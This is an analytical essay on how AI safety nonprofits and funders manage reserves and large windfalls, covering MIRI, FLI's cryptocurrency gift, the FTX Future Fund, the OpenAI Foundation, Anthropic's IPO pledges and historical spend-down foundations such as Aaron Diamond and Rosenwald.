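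A strict two-year reserve target can also slow hiring in the period that an organization considers most important. In December 2025, MIRI had enough money for about 15 months of spending and did not know whether it would hire one or two new communications staff or many more, partly because of funding.

One year of reserves is easy to defend even for an organization with very short timelines, because without it one funder's refusal can end the work. A second year is harder to defend. MIRI had good reason to want one in 2025, when it had not yet tested its new strategy on donors, but that reason weakened after two donors gave $12.9M within a few months.

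### Other organizations

| Organization | Goal | Published position |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Two years of planned spending | About 39 months in early 2026, at $8M a year |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 12 months | Over 12 months in October 2025, counting promised money |
| Forethought | Funding to June 2027 | In late 2025, funding to mid-December 2026 |
| Apart Research | 12 months of new funding | In spring 2025, funding to June 2025 |

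The Center on Long-Term Risk's funding fell short in late 2022, around the time that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. It cut its 2023 budget by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts, which together extended its runway to six months. It then asked for $750,000 to reach nine months, $2.17M to reach 12 or $3.18M to reach 15. It planned to reverse some of the budget cuts if it reached 12 months, so going from nine months to 12 would take $1.42M, nearly twice as much as going from six to nine.

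The Center on Long-Term Risk recovered within a year, with income about £1M above spending in 2023, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*. At the end of 2024 it had £2.5M in unrestricted reserves, slightly more than it spent that year. For 2026 it asked donors for $400,000 to expand while keeping 12 months of reserves.

Forethought, the research group that compared the leverage of different AI timelines, tells donors when its money will run out. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for $2.4M to continue its baseline budget of $4.1M a year from mid-December 2026 to June 2027, or $3.9M if it expanded to $5.1M a year. On the larger budget, its existing money would have run out about two months earlier. Forethought's director wrote during a hiring round that it might soon want to hire more people than it could pay.

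Apart Research, which runs weekend research events and a fellowship that bring new people into AI safety, had almost no money in reserve. In spring 2025, it announced that its funding would end in June and that it needed $954,800 to keep eight staff and its programs going for another 12 months (Apart Research, 2025). With $238,700 it could continue for three months, and with only $120,000 it would have to cut staff and all its programs.

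Apart Research later explained what had gone wrong. It had been confident of a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants from pooled donations, because it had done more than it promised with its previous grant. The fund's reviewer ranked the new application second among those they handled, but the fund was short of money and turned Apart down because of the grant's size. For general support, Apart otherwise depended mostly on Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It could raise money for specific research projects quite easily, but such money can't cover a gap in the general budget.

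Apart also blamed its own planning. Its income had risen each year from 2022 to 2024, and it had expanded assuming the growth would continue. It regretted treating past results as a guide to what funders would decide. Funders had also replied late, which Apart described as normal in the field.

A six-month reserve would have funded Apart Research to the end of 2025 without an emergency appeal. Apart would still have needed to raise more or spend less, because its new budget was about 40% larger than the $680,000 it had raised in the previous 12 months. Apart survived, and in late 2025 it was operating at capacity and asking for money to grow.

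Arkose, which introduced experienced machine learning researchers to AI safety, held calls with 311 of them before closing in 2025 for lack of funding. AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program, once had to freeze a year's salary for three staff and lost its operations coordinator. A small team that loses people this way may need months to rebuild, even after funding returns.

### Do large reserves put donors off?

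Some donors object to large reserves. The charity evaluator SoGive marked down the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, as "too rich". One commenter replied that judging charities by their reserves alone could reward waste, because a charity that saved money to protect its employees' jobs would be rated worse than one that spent it on a castle.

The objection is stronger when timelines are short. If MIRI keeps spending $8M a year, the money it had in early 2026 will last until spring 2029. An extra $1M would pay for work after that, which is of little use to a donor who thinks 2027 will be decisive. Such a donor would first want to know whether the gift would make MIRI spend more now.

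Some nonprofits promise to give away money they don't need. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a training nonprofit, has an *"Excess Assets" Policy* that commits it to granting out unrestricted money above a certain level, so that donors need not worry about whether it can use their gifts. Under a similar policy, GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, holds enough unrestricted money to operate for two years and designates the rest for grants.

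GiveWell's two-year reserve can require much less cash than MIRI's. GiveWell aims to have at least 12 months of reserves in each of the next 12 months, after counting a cautious estimate of new income. A nonprofit that spends $10M a year and can safely expect $6M in new income would need $14M today to have $10M left a year from now. With no expected income, it would need $20M. MIRI's $16M target assumed no income. That was prudent after six years without a fundraiser, but it would be too strict for an organization with reliable donors.

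MIRI's experience in 2026 suggests that a healthy balance doesn't always deter large donors. Moskovitz gave $10M after the fundraiser had brought in $3.4M and an anonymous donor had offered to complete the goal. A published target may even help raise money, since it shows donors how much is still needed. The anonymous donor gave $2.9M, slightly more than the remaining gap.

Funders also influence how much nonprofits keep in reserve. If it takes nine months to replace a grant, an organization with a 12-month grant must start looking for the next one after three months, when it has few results to show. With a three-year grant, it can work for 27 months first. Multi-year grants, which Coefficient Giving sometimes makes, reduce the reserve a grantee needs. A funder that makes only one-year grants for specific projects has little reason to object if its grantees save every unrestricted dollar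 they receive. The Kendeda Fund gave its grantees money specifically for reserves, and says these grants had an outsize effect on the grantees.

A funder can also hold reserves on behalf of nonprofits. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* advertises a pooled fund whose grantmakers can act within days on urgent opportunities. If ten nonprofits that each spend $5M a year hold two years of reserves, they hold $100M unspent in total. A shared fund of $25M could support any five of them for a year, but only if they need help at different times and the fund still has its money when they do. Apart's grant fell through because the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money too.

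## What happens when a very large sum arrives at once?

MIRI received about $20M in cryptocurrency gifts in 2021, enough to cover roughly three years of its costs. Since then, donors have given or promised sums many times larger to AI safety and related causes. In each of the four cases below, the reported amount was much more than anyone could soon spend, because prices fell before the recipient sold, the donor went bankrupt, or the money consisted of shares that were hard to turn into cash.

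### The Future of Life Institute

ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* collects the tax returns of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). They show that FLI spent $468,809 in 2020 and had never spent more than $3M in a year. In 2021 it recorded $670.5M in contributions, over 1,400 times its spending the year before. Nearly all of this came from Vitalik Buterin, who also gave MIRI its ether that spring. His gift to FLI was mostly Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose creators had sent him half the total supply without asking.

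A charity records a donated asset at its market price on the day it arrives. Nobody could have sold so many tokens of such a coin at that price, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lost $123.6M on its asset sales in 2021. FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* show a further $150.8M investment loss in 2022, equal to 28% of its net assets at the start of that year. The two losses total $274M, or 41% of the contributions FLI recorded in 2021.

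| Year | Donations and grants received | Gain or loss on investments | Grants and other spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5M | $0 | $0.5M | $2.4M |
| 2021 | $670.5M | −$123.6M | $16.1M | $537.1M |
| 2022 | $0.02M | −$150.8M | $379.0M | $11.6M |
| 2023 | $4.9M | $0.9M | $16.3M | $1.2M |
| 2024 | $21.1M | About $0 | $17.4M | $5.1M |

The table leaves out dividends and interest, which reached $4.4M in 2022 and were small in the other years.

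FLI granted $372.7M in 2022, or 69% of its opening net assets. That is a very fast spend-down by payout rate, but at least half of the money went to sister organizations: $162.6M to the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0M to the Future of Life Foundation, a figure that Cause IQ also lists. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* describes both as grants to establish related organizations and dates them to 2025, but the recipients' tax returns show that the money arrived in 2022. Kindora's list does not identify who received the other $185M that FLI granted that year.

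The Lightcone Foundation has no connection with Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong. According to its 2022 tax return, republished on the website Siviq, the foundation had no employees, made a single grant of $10M to a donor-advised fund, and ended the year with $147.7M. All four of its directors also sat on FLI's board. By then the $10M had counted as a grant twice, once when FLI gave it to the foundation and again when the foundation gave it to the fund's sponsor. It still had to be transferred at least once more before it paid for any work.

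Lightcone is a *supporting organization*, which counts as a public charity because it exists to support another one. It does not have to pass the public support test, and its type has no minimum payout. A board that wants to hold a windfall for a long time can therefore move it into an organization of this type without endangering the public charity status of the charity that does the work.

### How much of Buterin's gift is left?

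FLI now seems to be funded mainly by these related organizations. In 2024 it received $21.1M in contributions, but its return, also on Siviq, lists only $86,620 under the heading for ordinary donations. The rest was almost certainly listed under the heading for related organizations, since FLI takes no government money. An earlier version of Future of Life Institute's *Finances* is consistent with this. It put 2024 income from individual and new donors at $85,000 and said that the endowment covered the remaining costs.

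FLI's own balance sheet therefore understates its wealth. The audited accounts in Future of Life Institute (2026) show total assets of $5.7M at the end of 2025, enough for about six weeks of spending at that year's rate.

Roughly $120M to $310M remains, not counting investment returns or any grants that the related organizations made to others. The two related organizations received $187.6M in 2022, and Lightcone apparently received another $6.5M from FLI in 2023, for a total of about $194M. If the unidentified $185M also went to related organizations, the total was about $379M. The estimate subtracts from each total the roughly $70M that FLI has since drawn to pay for its work through 2025.

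The current version of the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Finances* puts 2025 spending at $46.2M and says most of it came from "funds functioning as an endowment". Accountants use this phrase for a quasi-endowment, which the board is free to spend. Lightcone's return lists all its assets as restricted by the donor, but the donor was FLI, whose directors run both organizations.

FLI is now spending down its money, even if it calls it an endowment. Spending $46.2M a year indefinitely would require an endowment of $924M at a 5% real return, well above even the recorded value of Buterin's gift. On the estimate above, the money would last between two and a half and seven years from the end of 2025.

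### Has FLI spent too slowly?

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI spent $16.3M that year, of which $6.5M apparently went to Lightcone. The remaining $9.8M was less than 7% of what Lightcone alone held at the start of the year. A private foundation with those assets would have had to pay out nearly as much, whatever its views on AI.

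If the unidentified $185M stayed with related organizations, FLI spent less than a perpetual endowment could have sustained. Five percent of $372.7M is $18.6M a year, and FLI spent $9.8M outside its own group in 2023 and $17.4M in 2024. Such low spending is hard to reconcile with the urgency of the letter. A donor who thought in 2023 that the decisive years were close would have wanted FLI to spend several times as much.

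Part of the explanation is that FLI had almost no staff when the money came. It paid less than $200,000 in salaries in 2021. By 2024 it had 29 employees and was paying large contractors for lobbying, communications and computer security research. If FLI had tried to spend $100M in its first year with Buterin's money, it would probably have wasted much of it.

FLI emphasizes its independence. It accepts no money from governments, large technology companies or any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, and it names Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. Musk had funded FLI's first AI safety grant program. FLI argues that Buterin's gift lets it pursue its mission without compromise, and says that he has no role in its decisions. This independence is a serious reason to hold a large reserve, because FLI has ruled out many of the richest funders and would find it hard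 to replace Buterin's money.

But independence can't justify keeping the whole sum. FLI spent $46.2M in 2025, of which $26.7M went to other charities as grants. Its own costs, including staff, contractors, advertising and travel, were about $19.5M. Two years of those costs would be $39M, and five years would be just under $100M. A reserve of that size would keep FLI's position in public debate safe. Anything above it is money for grants, and holding it is justified only if the grants will do more good later.

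Independence from donors also makes an organization less accountable. In 2024, FLI raised $85,000 from individual and new donors, about 0.5% of its budget, so those donors could not have influenced it by withholding their gifts. Its five directors decide how fast to spend, with little outside influence.

FLI spent 2.7 times as much in 2025 as in 2024. Most of the increase came from grants, which rose from $7.5M to $26.7M. Staff costs were only 11% of the 2025 total. An organization that spends this way can increase its spending without much hiring and reduce it later without laying off many people.

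### The FTX Future Fund

Buterin's tokens lost value, but FLI owned them and could sell them, whereas the FTX Future Fund's grantees depended on a fortune that still belonged to the donor.

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. The fund planned to give at least $100M in its first year and possibly as much as $1B. Bankman-Fried had promised to give away all his wealth over time. Fortune (2022) reported that estimates had once put it above $22B.

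The fund moved extremely fast for a philanthropy. It gave more than a hundred people outside the fund budgets for making grants, and by September it had committed about $160M. Cornell University received $1.5M for AI safety research. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, received $1.25M.

The fund had no endowment, so it could pay the grants it had committed to only while FTX had money. On November 10, 2022, its staff resigned and warned that many of those grants would probably go unpaid. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Bankman-Fried's other philanthropy failed too. The news organization ProPublica had received only about a third of the $5M it was counting on from his family foundation.

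Charities could also lose money they had already received. When a company goes bankrupt, the people who manage its estate can try to recover, or *claw back*, payments it made in the previous two years if it was insolvent at the time and received nothing of similar value in return. Some state laws allow them to recover older payments. Donations are especially vulnerable because the donor gets nothing of similar value for them. A charity may have to return a donation even if it accepted the money in good faith.

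Suppose a new research group received $1M from the fund in August 2022 and had spent $250,000 by November. The remaining $750,000 would normally last nine months at $1M a year. But if the estate demanded the full $1M back, the group would be $250,000 short. That risk alone would have led a careful board to stop spending at once.

The Alignment Research Center decided that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors, and said it would return its whole grant. Effective Ventures, a charity that then housed several effective altruism organizations, agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8M, which was everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

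Organizations that had never taken FTX money also suffered. During 2022 many people left their jobs to start AI safety projects because money seemed easy to get. When the FTX money vanished, these projects applied to the remaining funders, which now had more applicants but no additional money. If a field's funding doubles from $100M to $200M a year, then falls back once organizations have grown to use it, funders have to turn down half of what those organizations plan to spend. They will reject some projects that they would have supported before the boom.

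The episode does not show that the Future Fund should have given more slowly. A slower fund would have paid out less before the collapse, and its grantees would have been left with more unpaid promises. The better course would have been for grantees to discount promised money from the start. If a donor promises five equal payments, one now and one in each of the next four years, and there is a 10% chance each year that the fortune disappears, the promise is worth about 82% of its face value:

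(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) / 5 = 0.82

The last payment has a 34% chance of never coming. A nonprofit that counts on that payment to hire permanent staff takes a larger risk than it would estimate from the average.

FTX and its executives had also invested $500M in Anthropic. The estate sold those shares in 2024 for about $1.3B, which went to creditors.

### The OpenAI Foundation

By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation legally owns enormous wealth but has distributed little of it. The foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, took its present name in October 2025, when its operating company became a public benefit corporation. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), it held $140.2B in equity and $26.8B in rights to further shares at the end of that year. It granted about $41M to more than 200 organizations during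 2025.

That is a payout rate of 0.025%, 1/200 of the minimum for a private foundation. The minimum does not apply, because OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its tax returns as a public charity. The comparison is also somewhat unfair because the foundation held its stake in this form for only about two months of 2025. In 2026 it approved about $1B in grants. It has also pledged $25B, with no end date.

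| Giving | Amount per year | Share of $167B |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in 2025 | $41M | 0.025% |
| Grants approved in 2026 | About $1B | 0.6% |
| $25B pledge, paid over 25 years | $1B | 0.6% |
| $25B pledge, paid over 10 years | $2.5B | 1.5% |
| $25B pledge, paid over 3 years | $8.3B | 5% |

Because the $25B pledge has no end date, its annual payout rate can't be calculated. Depending on how many years the grants take, the foundation could give more slowly than any ordinary foundation or at about the pace of a typical one. The whole pledge is 15% of its stake, so it could fulfill the pledge and keep the other 85%. If its shares rise by more than 0.6% a year, it can grant $1B a year and still become richer.

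The percentages make the foundation look less generous than it is, because it could not spend $167B even if it wanted to. The $26.8B in rights is presumably the warrant OpenAI announced in October 2025, which gives the foundation more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Nobody can use that money before 2040, which is far too late on almost any short timeline. The shares the foundation already holds pay no dividends, so to use them it has to sell some, borrow against them or give them away.

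OpenAI's shares had no public market at the end of 2025. That October, current and former employees sold about $6.6B of stock to investors in an organized sale, one of the largest of its kind. A 5% payout would have required the foundation to sell about $8.4B a year. It might well have found buyers, but it would have been competing with OpenAI, which was raising money from the same investors. Its sales might also have lowered the price of the shares it kept, since investors tend to worry when the owner that knows a company best is selling.

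Payout rates can therefore mislead when most of a fund is illiquid. Suppose, for illustration, that the foundation could sell only 2% of its equity each year without depressing the price. It would then have $2.8B to spend, and grants of $1B would be 36% of that. The foundation has not published how much it thinks it could sell, so outsiders can't tell whether it is unable to give faster or has chosen not to.

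The value of the stake is also uncertain. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) put the foundation's share of OpenAI at 26% and its worth at about $130B, less than at the end of 2025. When OpenAI's valuation changes by $100B, the stake gains or loses $26B, which is more than the whole pledge. A fixed dollar pledge at least protects grantees from these swings, as long as the foundation sells shares early enough to pay it.

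The foundation can appoint OpenAI's board, which may matter more for AI safety than any grant it makes. This power comes from special governance rights that are separate from its economic stake, so it could sell a large part of its $140B of stock and still choose the directors. Control is therefore a much weaker reason to keep the stock than to keep those rights.

Only some of the money is meant for AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's three initial programs cover life sciences, civil society and what it calls AI resilience (technical work to reduce AI's risks and secure its benefits). The foundation was still recruiting staff in August 2026. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, joined its board that September. If the AI Futures Project is right that superhuman AI researchers will exist in 2027, the foundation will have given away only about 1%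 of its wealth by then, unless it sharply increases its grants.

### Anthropic's listing

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each in its initial public offering on November 18, 2026, raising $81.3B at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first trading day and at $87.64 two trading days later.

Anthropic, its employees and its founders have all promised shares to good causes. At $87.64 a share, the promises are worth about $260B, but very little of that was available to charities at the end of November. It helps to separate money that has been *pledged*, money that has been *transferred* to a fund or charity, and money that is *spendable* because its holder can sell the shares and give away the proceeds.

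| Source | Value at $87.64 a share | Position in late November 2026 | When it could become spendable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $74B | Transferred, but only to a company that Anthropic owns | No timetable |
| Employees' pledged shares | About $21B | Mostly pledged | From spring 2027 for many employees |
| Anthropic's match | About $49B | Depends on employees' pledges | No earlier than the employees' gifts |
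| Founders' pledge | About $118B | Pledged, revocable | Partly around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares into the Public Benefit Fund, equal to 5% of the company as of June 30. Its board may add another 2% of the company each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If the baseline is the $83 offering price, as Canelakes reports from TechCrunch, the first addition would come at about $124.50 a share.

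The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, so Anthropic still controls the shares. Olson explains that this structure lets the fund pay people directly as well as give to nonprofits. A private foundation with $74B would have to pay out roughly $3.7B a year, but this fund has no legal minimum, and Anthropic has announced no payout schedule.

AI safety groups should also not assume that much of the fund is for them. Anthropic plans to keep its own AI safety and interpretability research inside the company, and sees the fund as a way to support other kinds of giving on a larger scale. It has mentioned work on AI's effects on jobs as one possible use, and has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

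About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a program that matches the shares they pledge. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each one pledged by newer employees. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged $23B and the match would add $53B. Those figures imply an average match of 2.3 to 1, with about two thirds of the pledged value coming from employees who qualify for the higher rate.

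Most holders are subject to a *lock-up*, an agreement not to sell for a set time after the listing. It could last 180 days, until mid-May 2027, or end sooner, after the company's first-quarter results. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until it ends. If they give to a donor-advised fund, a charity may still wait years to receive the money.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The Associated Press valued this at $112B at the offering price. Anthropic described the pledges in its listing filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the amounts, timing or recipients. Their lock-up lasts up to a year, with some shares eligible for release after about six months. The widely reported estimate of $156B for Anthropic's charitable commitments does not include these pledges.

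KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes two of the founders discussing which charities do the most good when they were still doctoral students. This long-standing interest makes the founders more likely to keep their word, but a nonprofit can't pay salaries with the money until it arrives.

All of these figures depend on the share price. In the two trading days after TechCrunch's estimate, the price fell from about $95 to $87.64, which cut the combined value of the fund, employee pledges and match by $12B, about three times what Coefficient Giving had granted in total by late 2025. Each $1 change in the price changes the value of the Public Benefit Fund alone by $0.85B.

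This many shares are hard to turn into cash quickly, even when they trade every day. The fund holds 86% as many shares as Anthropic sold in its record offering, so selling them all quickly would be like holding a second offering of nearly the same size. The fund would have to sell over years, or give shares to charities and let them decide when to sell.

Anthropic has committed much less money outside these channels. These commitments include $200M to study and address AI's effects on the labor market, $150M for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50M for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Bay Area money goes through a donor-advised fund and runs through 2027. Its first grants totaled $500,000 and went to a food bank and other local causes. Anthropic has also given $40M to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, though this is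 political spending rather than charity.

The AI Futures Project's model has a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Most employees can't give their shares until after that, and the founders' lock-up could last until November 2027. If that forecast is right, much of the largest windfall ever promised to the field will become spendable only after the event it was meant to help people prepare for.

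Unlike FTX, Anthropic has publicly traded shares and audited accounts, and it has already moved 5% of the company into the fund. The more likely dangers are that the share price falls, donors wait to give, or they choose causes other than AI safety. People whose wealth comes from Anthropic may also prefer technical research that an AI company can use over campaigns to stop AI development. Groups that want a halt therefore have the strongest reason to keep reserves from other sources, as FLI does.

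Nonprofits are already preparing to expand, according to KQED. Planning costs little, but a group that hires in December 2026, relying on pledges from employees, would have to pay its new staff for about five months before most of those donors could give anything, and then wait for them to choose recipients. An organization with as little in reserve as Apart Research had in spring 2025 could close before any of the money arrived.

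## What did earlier foundations gain or lose by spending everything?

The donors who have pledged Anthropic shares must decide how quickly to give the money away once they can sell. American philanthropists have argued over this since at least the 1920s, and several large foundations have since spent everything. Of these, the Aaron Diamond Foundation is the closest parallel to a funder who expects transformative AI soon, because it spent down while an epidemic was killing more people each year.

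### Rosenwald's case against permanence

Julius Rosenwald made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck. In 1928 he added about $2M to his foundation, the Rosenwald Fund, bringing it to $20M, and required it to spend all its capital and income within 25 years of his death. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald’s Crusade*, by his grandson and biographer Peter Ascoli, explains his reasons. Rosenwald thought that trustees with a large permanent fund tend to protect the capital, and even add to it, when they should be looking for good ways to use it. He also thought organizations that expect to last forever become bureaucratic. He argued that nobody could know what later generations would need, and that those generations could pay for it themselves.

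One of his examples was a fund that Bryan Mullanphy set up to help travelers stranded in St. Louis on their way west by covered wagon. Railways soon made it pointless. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?*, changing the fund's purpose took seven court cases over more than 30 years. An endowment restricted to AI safety research could also become obsolete if AI systems were able to do that research at almost no cost.

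Rosenwald's practical advice was moderate. He suggested that donors let trustees spend up to 5% or 10% of the capital in any year, on top of the income, if they saw a good use for it. With a 5% return, that allows annual payouts of up to 10% or 15%.

Rosenwald's own fund had grown to $40M just before the stock market crash of 1929, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Rosenwald Fund*. Sears shares then lost most of their value, so the fund would have done better to spend more before the crash. It closed in 1948, nine years before its deadline. A few rich donors followed Rosenwald's advice, but Ascoli concedes that the campaign had little lasting effect.

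### The defense of permanence

A. Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard, replied to Rosenwald that later generations might not be as generous. Needs may also arise that nobody is working on yet. The Rockefeller Foundation began in 1913, and 30 years later it started the Mexican farming program in which Norman Borlaug bred high-yield wheat. It could not have paid for that program if it had spent everything in its first 25 years.

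Defenders of perpetual endowments also argue that a foundation with its own capital can support unpopular work without asking anyone for money, and that a foundation that closes dismisses its staff when they know the field best.

Short timelines weaken the argument from future needs, because the need that AI safety donors care about most would arrive soon. The formal case for waiting also rests on investment returns and learning. The argument from skill is strongest for an operating nonprofit, whose value lies mostly in its researchers.

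Some donors limit their foundation's life because they fear later trustees will ignore their wishes. Michael Joyce, a conservative foundation executive, thought legal, cultural and political pressure could keep trustees close to the founder's aims. At the Aaron Diamond Foundation, the founder's associates began to ignore his wishes within months of his death.

### The Aaron Diamond Foundation and AIDS

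Aaron Diamond, a New York property developer, and his wife Irene had a foundation that had been nearly inactive since 1955. In early 1984 they decided to start running it in earnest and spend all its money within ten years, hoping that concentrated giving would make a visible difference. Diamond died a few weeks later and left the foundation half of an estate worth nearly $380M.

According to *The Aaron Diamond Foundation* (Nash, 2006), a Duke University teaching case, other board members told Vincent McGee, a consultant who became the executive director, that they would of course ignore the ten-year limit. Irene Diamond spent nearly $20M of her own money on legal fees and settlements to remove them. The foundation did not begin receiving its money until May 1986, and the new board set December 31, 1996, as its closing date.

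Even then it took time to speed up:

| Year | Grants | Share of assets at the start of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $3.1M | About 2% |
| 1987 | $8.9M | 7% |
| 1988 | $18.6M | 15% |
| 1989–1996 | About $21M to $24M a year | Unknown |

The 1986 percentage is based on the $150M the foundation held when grantmaking began, according to the Center for Strategic Philanthropy and Civil Society's *Aaron Diamond Foundation*. The last row is an average based on total grants of $200M to $220M. With a 5% real return, spending $150M evenly over ten years would have meant paying out about $19M a year. The foundation didn't approach that pace until its third year.

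The Aaron Diamond Foundation was also slow to concentrate on AIDS. Its early medical grants followed Irene Diamond's interests, including the heart disease that had killed her husband. In 1987 AIDS research received $1.06M, about 12% of that year's grants. Alfred Gellhorn, a medical adviser, persuaded the board to give AIDS priority because the government and other foundations already funded cancer and heart disease research generously.

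In October 1987 New York's health commissioner, Stephen Joseph, proposed a laboratory for basic research on the virus. The city would provide rent-free space for 20 years and $3.4M for renovation. Joseph, who had been looking for donors for almost a year, asked the foundation to bring together 10 to 15 others to raise the remaining $5M to $6M for the first few years. Irene Diamond responded, "If we do this, it will take forever!"

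She went ahead without assembling the group. Rockefeller University (1996) reports that the foundation gave $11M in 1989 to create the Aaron Diamond AIDS Research Center, about twice what Joseph had said he needed. A perpetual foundation could not easily have done this. With $150M, it could have spent about $7.5M a year, and the 40% that the Diamonds wanted to go to medical research would have been about $3M. The founding grant would have taken almost four years of that medical budget.

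The center officially opened in April 1991, three and a half years after Joseph's proposal. In 1995 its director, David Ho, and his colleagues reported that HIV multiplies rapidly throughout the infection, which helped explain why treatment with a single drug failed. They then helped show that a combination of drugs could suppress the virus. Deaths from AIDS in the United States fell from about 50,000 in 1995 to just over 20,000 in 1997.

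The Aaron Diamond AIDS Research Center's *Our Legacy* describes the center as a major driving force behind the new treatment. McGee, quoted in Noozhawk, believes the results would have come later without the foundation's money. He is probably right, but the delay might have been short. A team at the University of Alabama published the same finding about HIV in the same issue of *Nature*, drug companies developed the drugs, and the federal government was already spending more than $1B a year on AIDS research. Still, if the center brought the fall in deaths forward by even one month, it saved more than 2,000 lives in the United States alone.

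The foundation closed on time. That year the center had 50 scientists, a $6.7M research budget and federal grants, and the foundation was paying for an $11M expansion that would double the center's space. The center joined Columbia University in 2020, which gave it a permanent home, according to Rockefeller University's *Aaron Diamond AIDS Research Center will end 23-year affiliation with Rockefeller*. The foundation is best known for funding AIDS research, on which it spent about $50M of the $220M total reported in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Aaron Diamond Foundation Unmasks HIV’s Weak Spots*.

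The family also still had money and experience after the closing. The New York Public Library's *Irene Diamond Fund records* describe a second fund, which Irene Diamond ran with McGee as vice president. The fund had to spend its assets within ten years of her death.

### Olin, Atlantic and Gates

John M. Olin, a conservative industrialist, wanted his foundation to close after he and his hand-picked successors had died. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that he was troubled that other conservative donors' foundations had become more liberal. Before his foundation closed in 2005, it gave away about $370M, much of it to conservative scholars, think tanks and university programs in law and economics. It was an early supporter of the Federalist Society, the network of conservative lawyers that later greatly influenced the choice of federal judges.

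Spending slowly contributed to Olin's success, though admirers usually credit its limited life. Its investments returned 12% to 18% a year during the long rise in stocks from 1982 to 2000, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *How spend-down can work for ideological giving*. At 15% a year, $1M invested for those 18 years would have grown to about $12M, or roughly $7M after inflation. Much of Olin's influence came from supporting students and young scholars, who needed decades to reach important positions. An AI safety funder with short timelines can't count on similar investment growth or on having decades for its grantees to advance.

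*The Right Is Disarming in Philanthropy's War of Ideas*, an opinion article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, argues that such closings have weakened conservatives. Among the 64 policy-focused foundations it covers, those on the left held $38.4B in 2014 and those on the right held $7.4B. Closings explain little of this $31B gap, since everything Olin gave away equals only about 1% of it. The concern that closings weaken a movement is more relevant to a field with few funders, such as AI safety.

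Atlantic Philanthropies, the foundation of the duty-free shopping magnate Charles Feeney, decided in 2002 that it would eventually close. It made its last commitments in 2016 and closed in 2020, having given more than $8B over 37 years, according to its *Our Story*. The foundation's *Harvest Time* (2015) notes that it could make much larger grants each year because it wasn't preserving its endowment. Its final and largest series of grants created the Atlantic Fellows, a leadership program meant to continue long after the foundation closed. Like the Future of Life Institute's transfers to its sister organizations, these grants counted as spending years before the recipients had used all the money.

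The Gates Foundation's spend-down is the largest so far. In *My new deadline*, Bill Gates announced in 2025 that the foundation would spend more than $200B and close on December 31, 2045, instead of several decades after its founders' deaths as originally planned. Gates says there are too many urgent problems for him to hold on to the money, and he doesn't want people to say that he died rich. He also says that the foundation can now reach its goals sooner and that a definite plan gives its partners more certainty.

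The foundation attributes the change to "urgency and opportunity" in a statement quoted in Health Policy Watch's *Gates Foundation to Spend $200 Billion on 20-Year Path to Closing Down*. The foundation's *The road to 2045* (2026) adds that child deaths almost certainly rose in 2025, for the first time this century. Gates mentions AI as a source of new opportunities but doesn't give it as a reason to hurry. If the foundation spends $10B a year, it will have used only about an eighth of the $200B by the end of 2027.

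### After the polio vaccine

In 1938, Franklin Roosevelt founded the charity now called the March of Dimes to fight polio. It paid for patients' care and for research, including Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine. In 1954 it ran a field trial of the vaccine involving about 1.8 million children. It also committed about $9M to buying vaccine before anyone knew the result. The charity would have wasted that money if the vaccine had failed, but the vaccine worked, and the early purchase allowed vaccination to begin almost as soon as scientists announced the result in April 1955.

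Polio cases in the United States fell from nearly 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957. The March of Dimes had largely achieved its purpose, but it still had a research program and thousands of volunteers who knew how to raise money. In 1958 it turned to birth defects, and today it works to improve the health of mothers and babies.

The March of Dimes's change of purpose after polio supports the argument that accumulated skill is worth keeping, but it does little to support perpetual endowments. The charity relied mainly on yearly donations, so its donors could have ended it by giving elsewhere. A nonprofit that wants to be able to change its purpose needs enough money to survive the change, which a normal operating reserve could provide. An AI safety group might also find its skills less useful than the March of Dimes did, because transformative AI could take over much of the work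 it knows how to do, whereas beating polio left other medical problems for the charity's staff and volunteers to work on.

### How common are limited lives, and do they work better?

In a 2009 Foundation Center survey of more than 1,000 family foundations in the United States, 63% expected to be permanent, about 12% planned a limited life and the rest had not decided. The most common reason for planning to close was to have more effect while the founder was alive. Limited lives were more common among the 64 policy-focused foundations in the Chronicle's article, 15 of which (23%) had confirmed plans to shut down.

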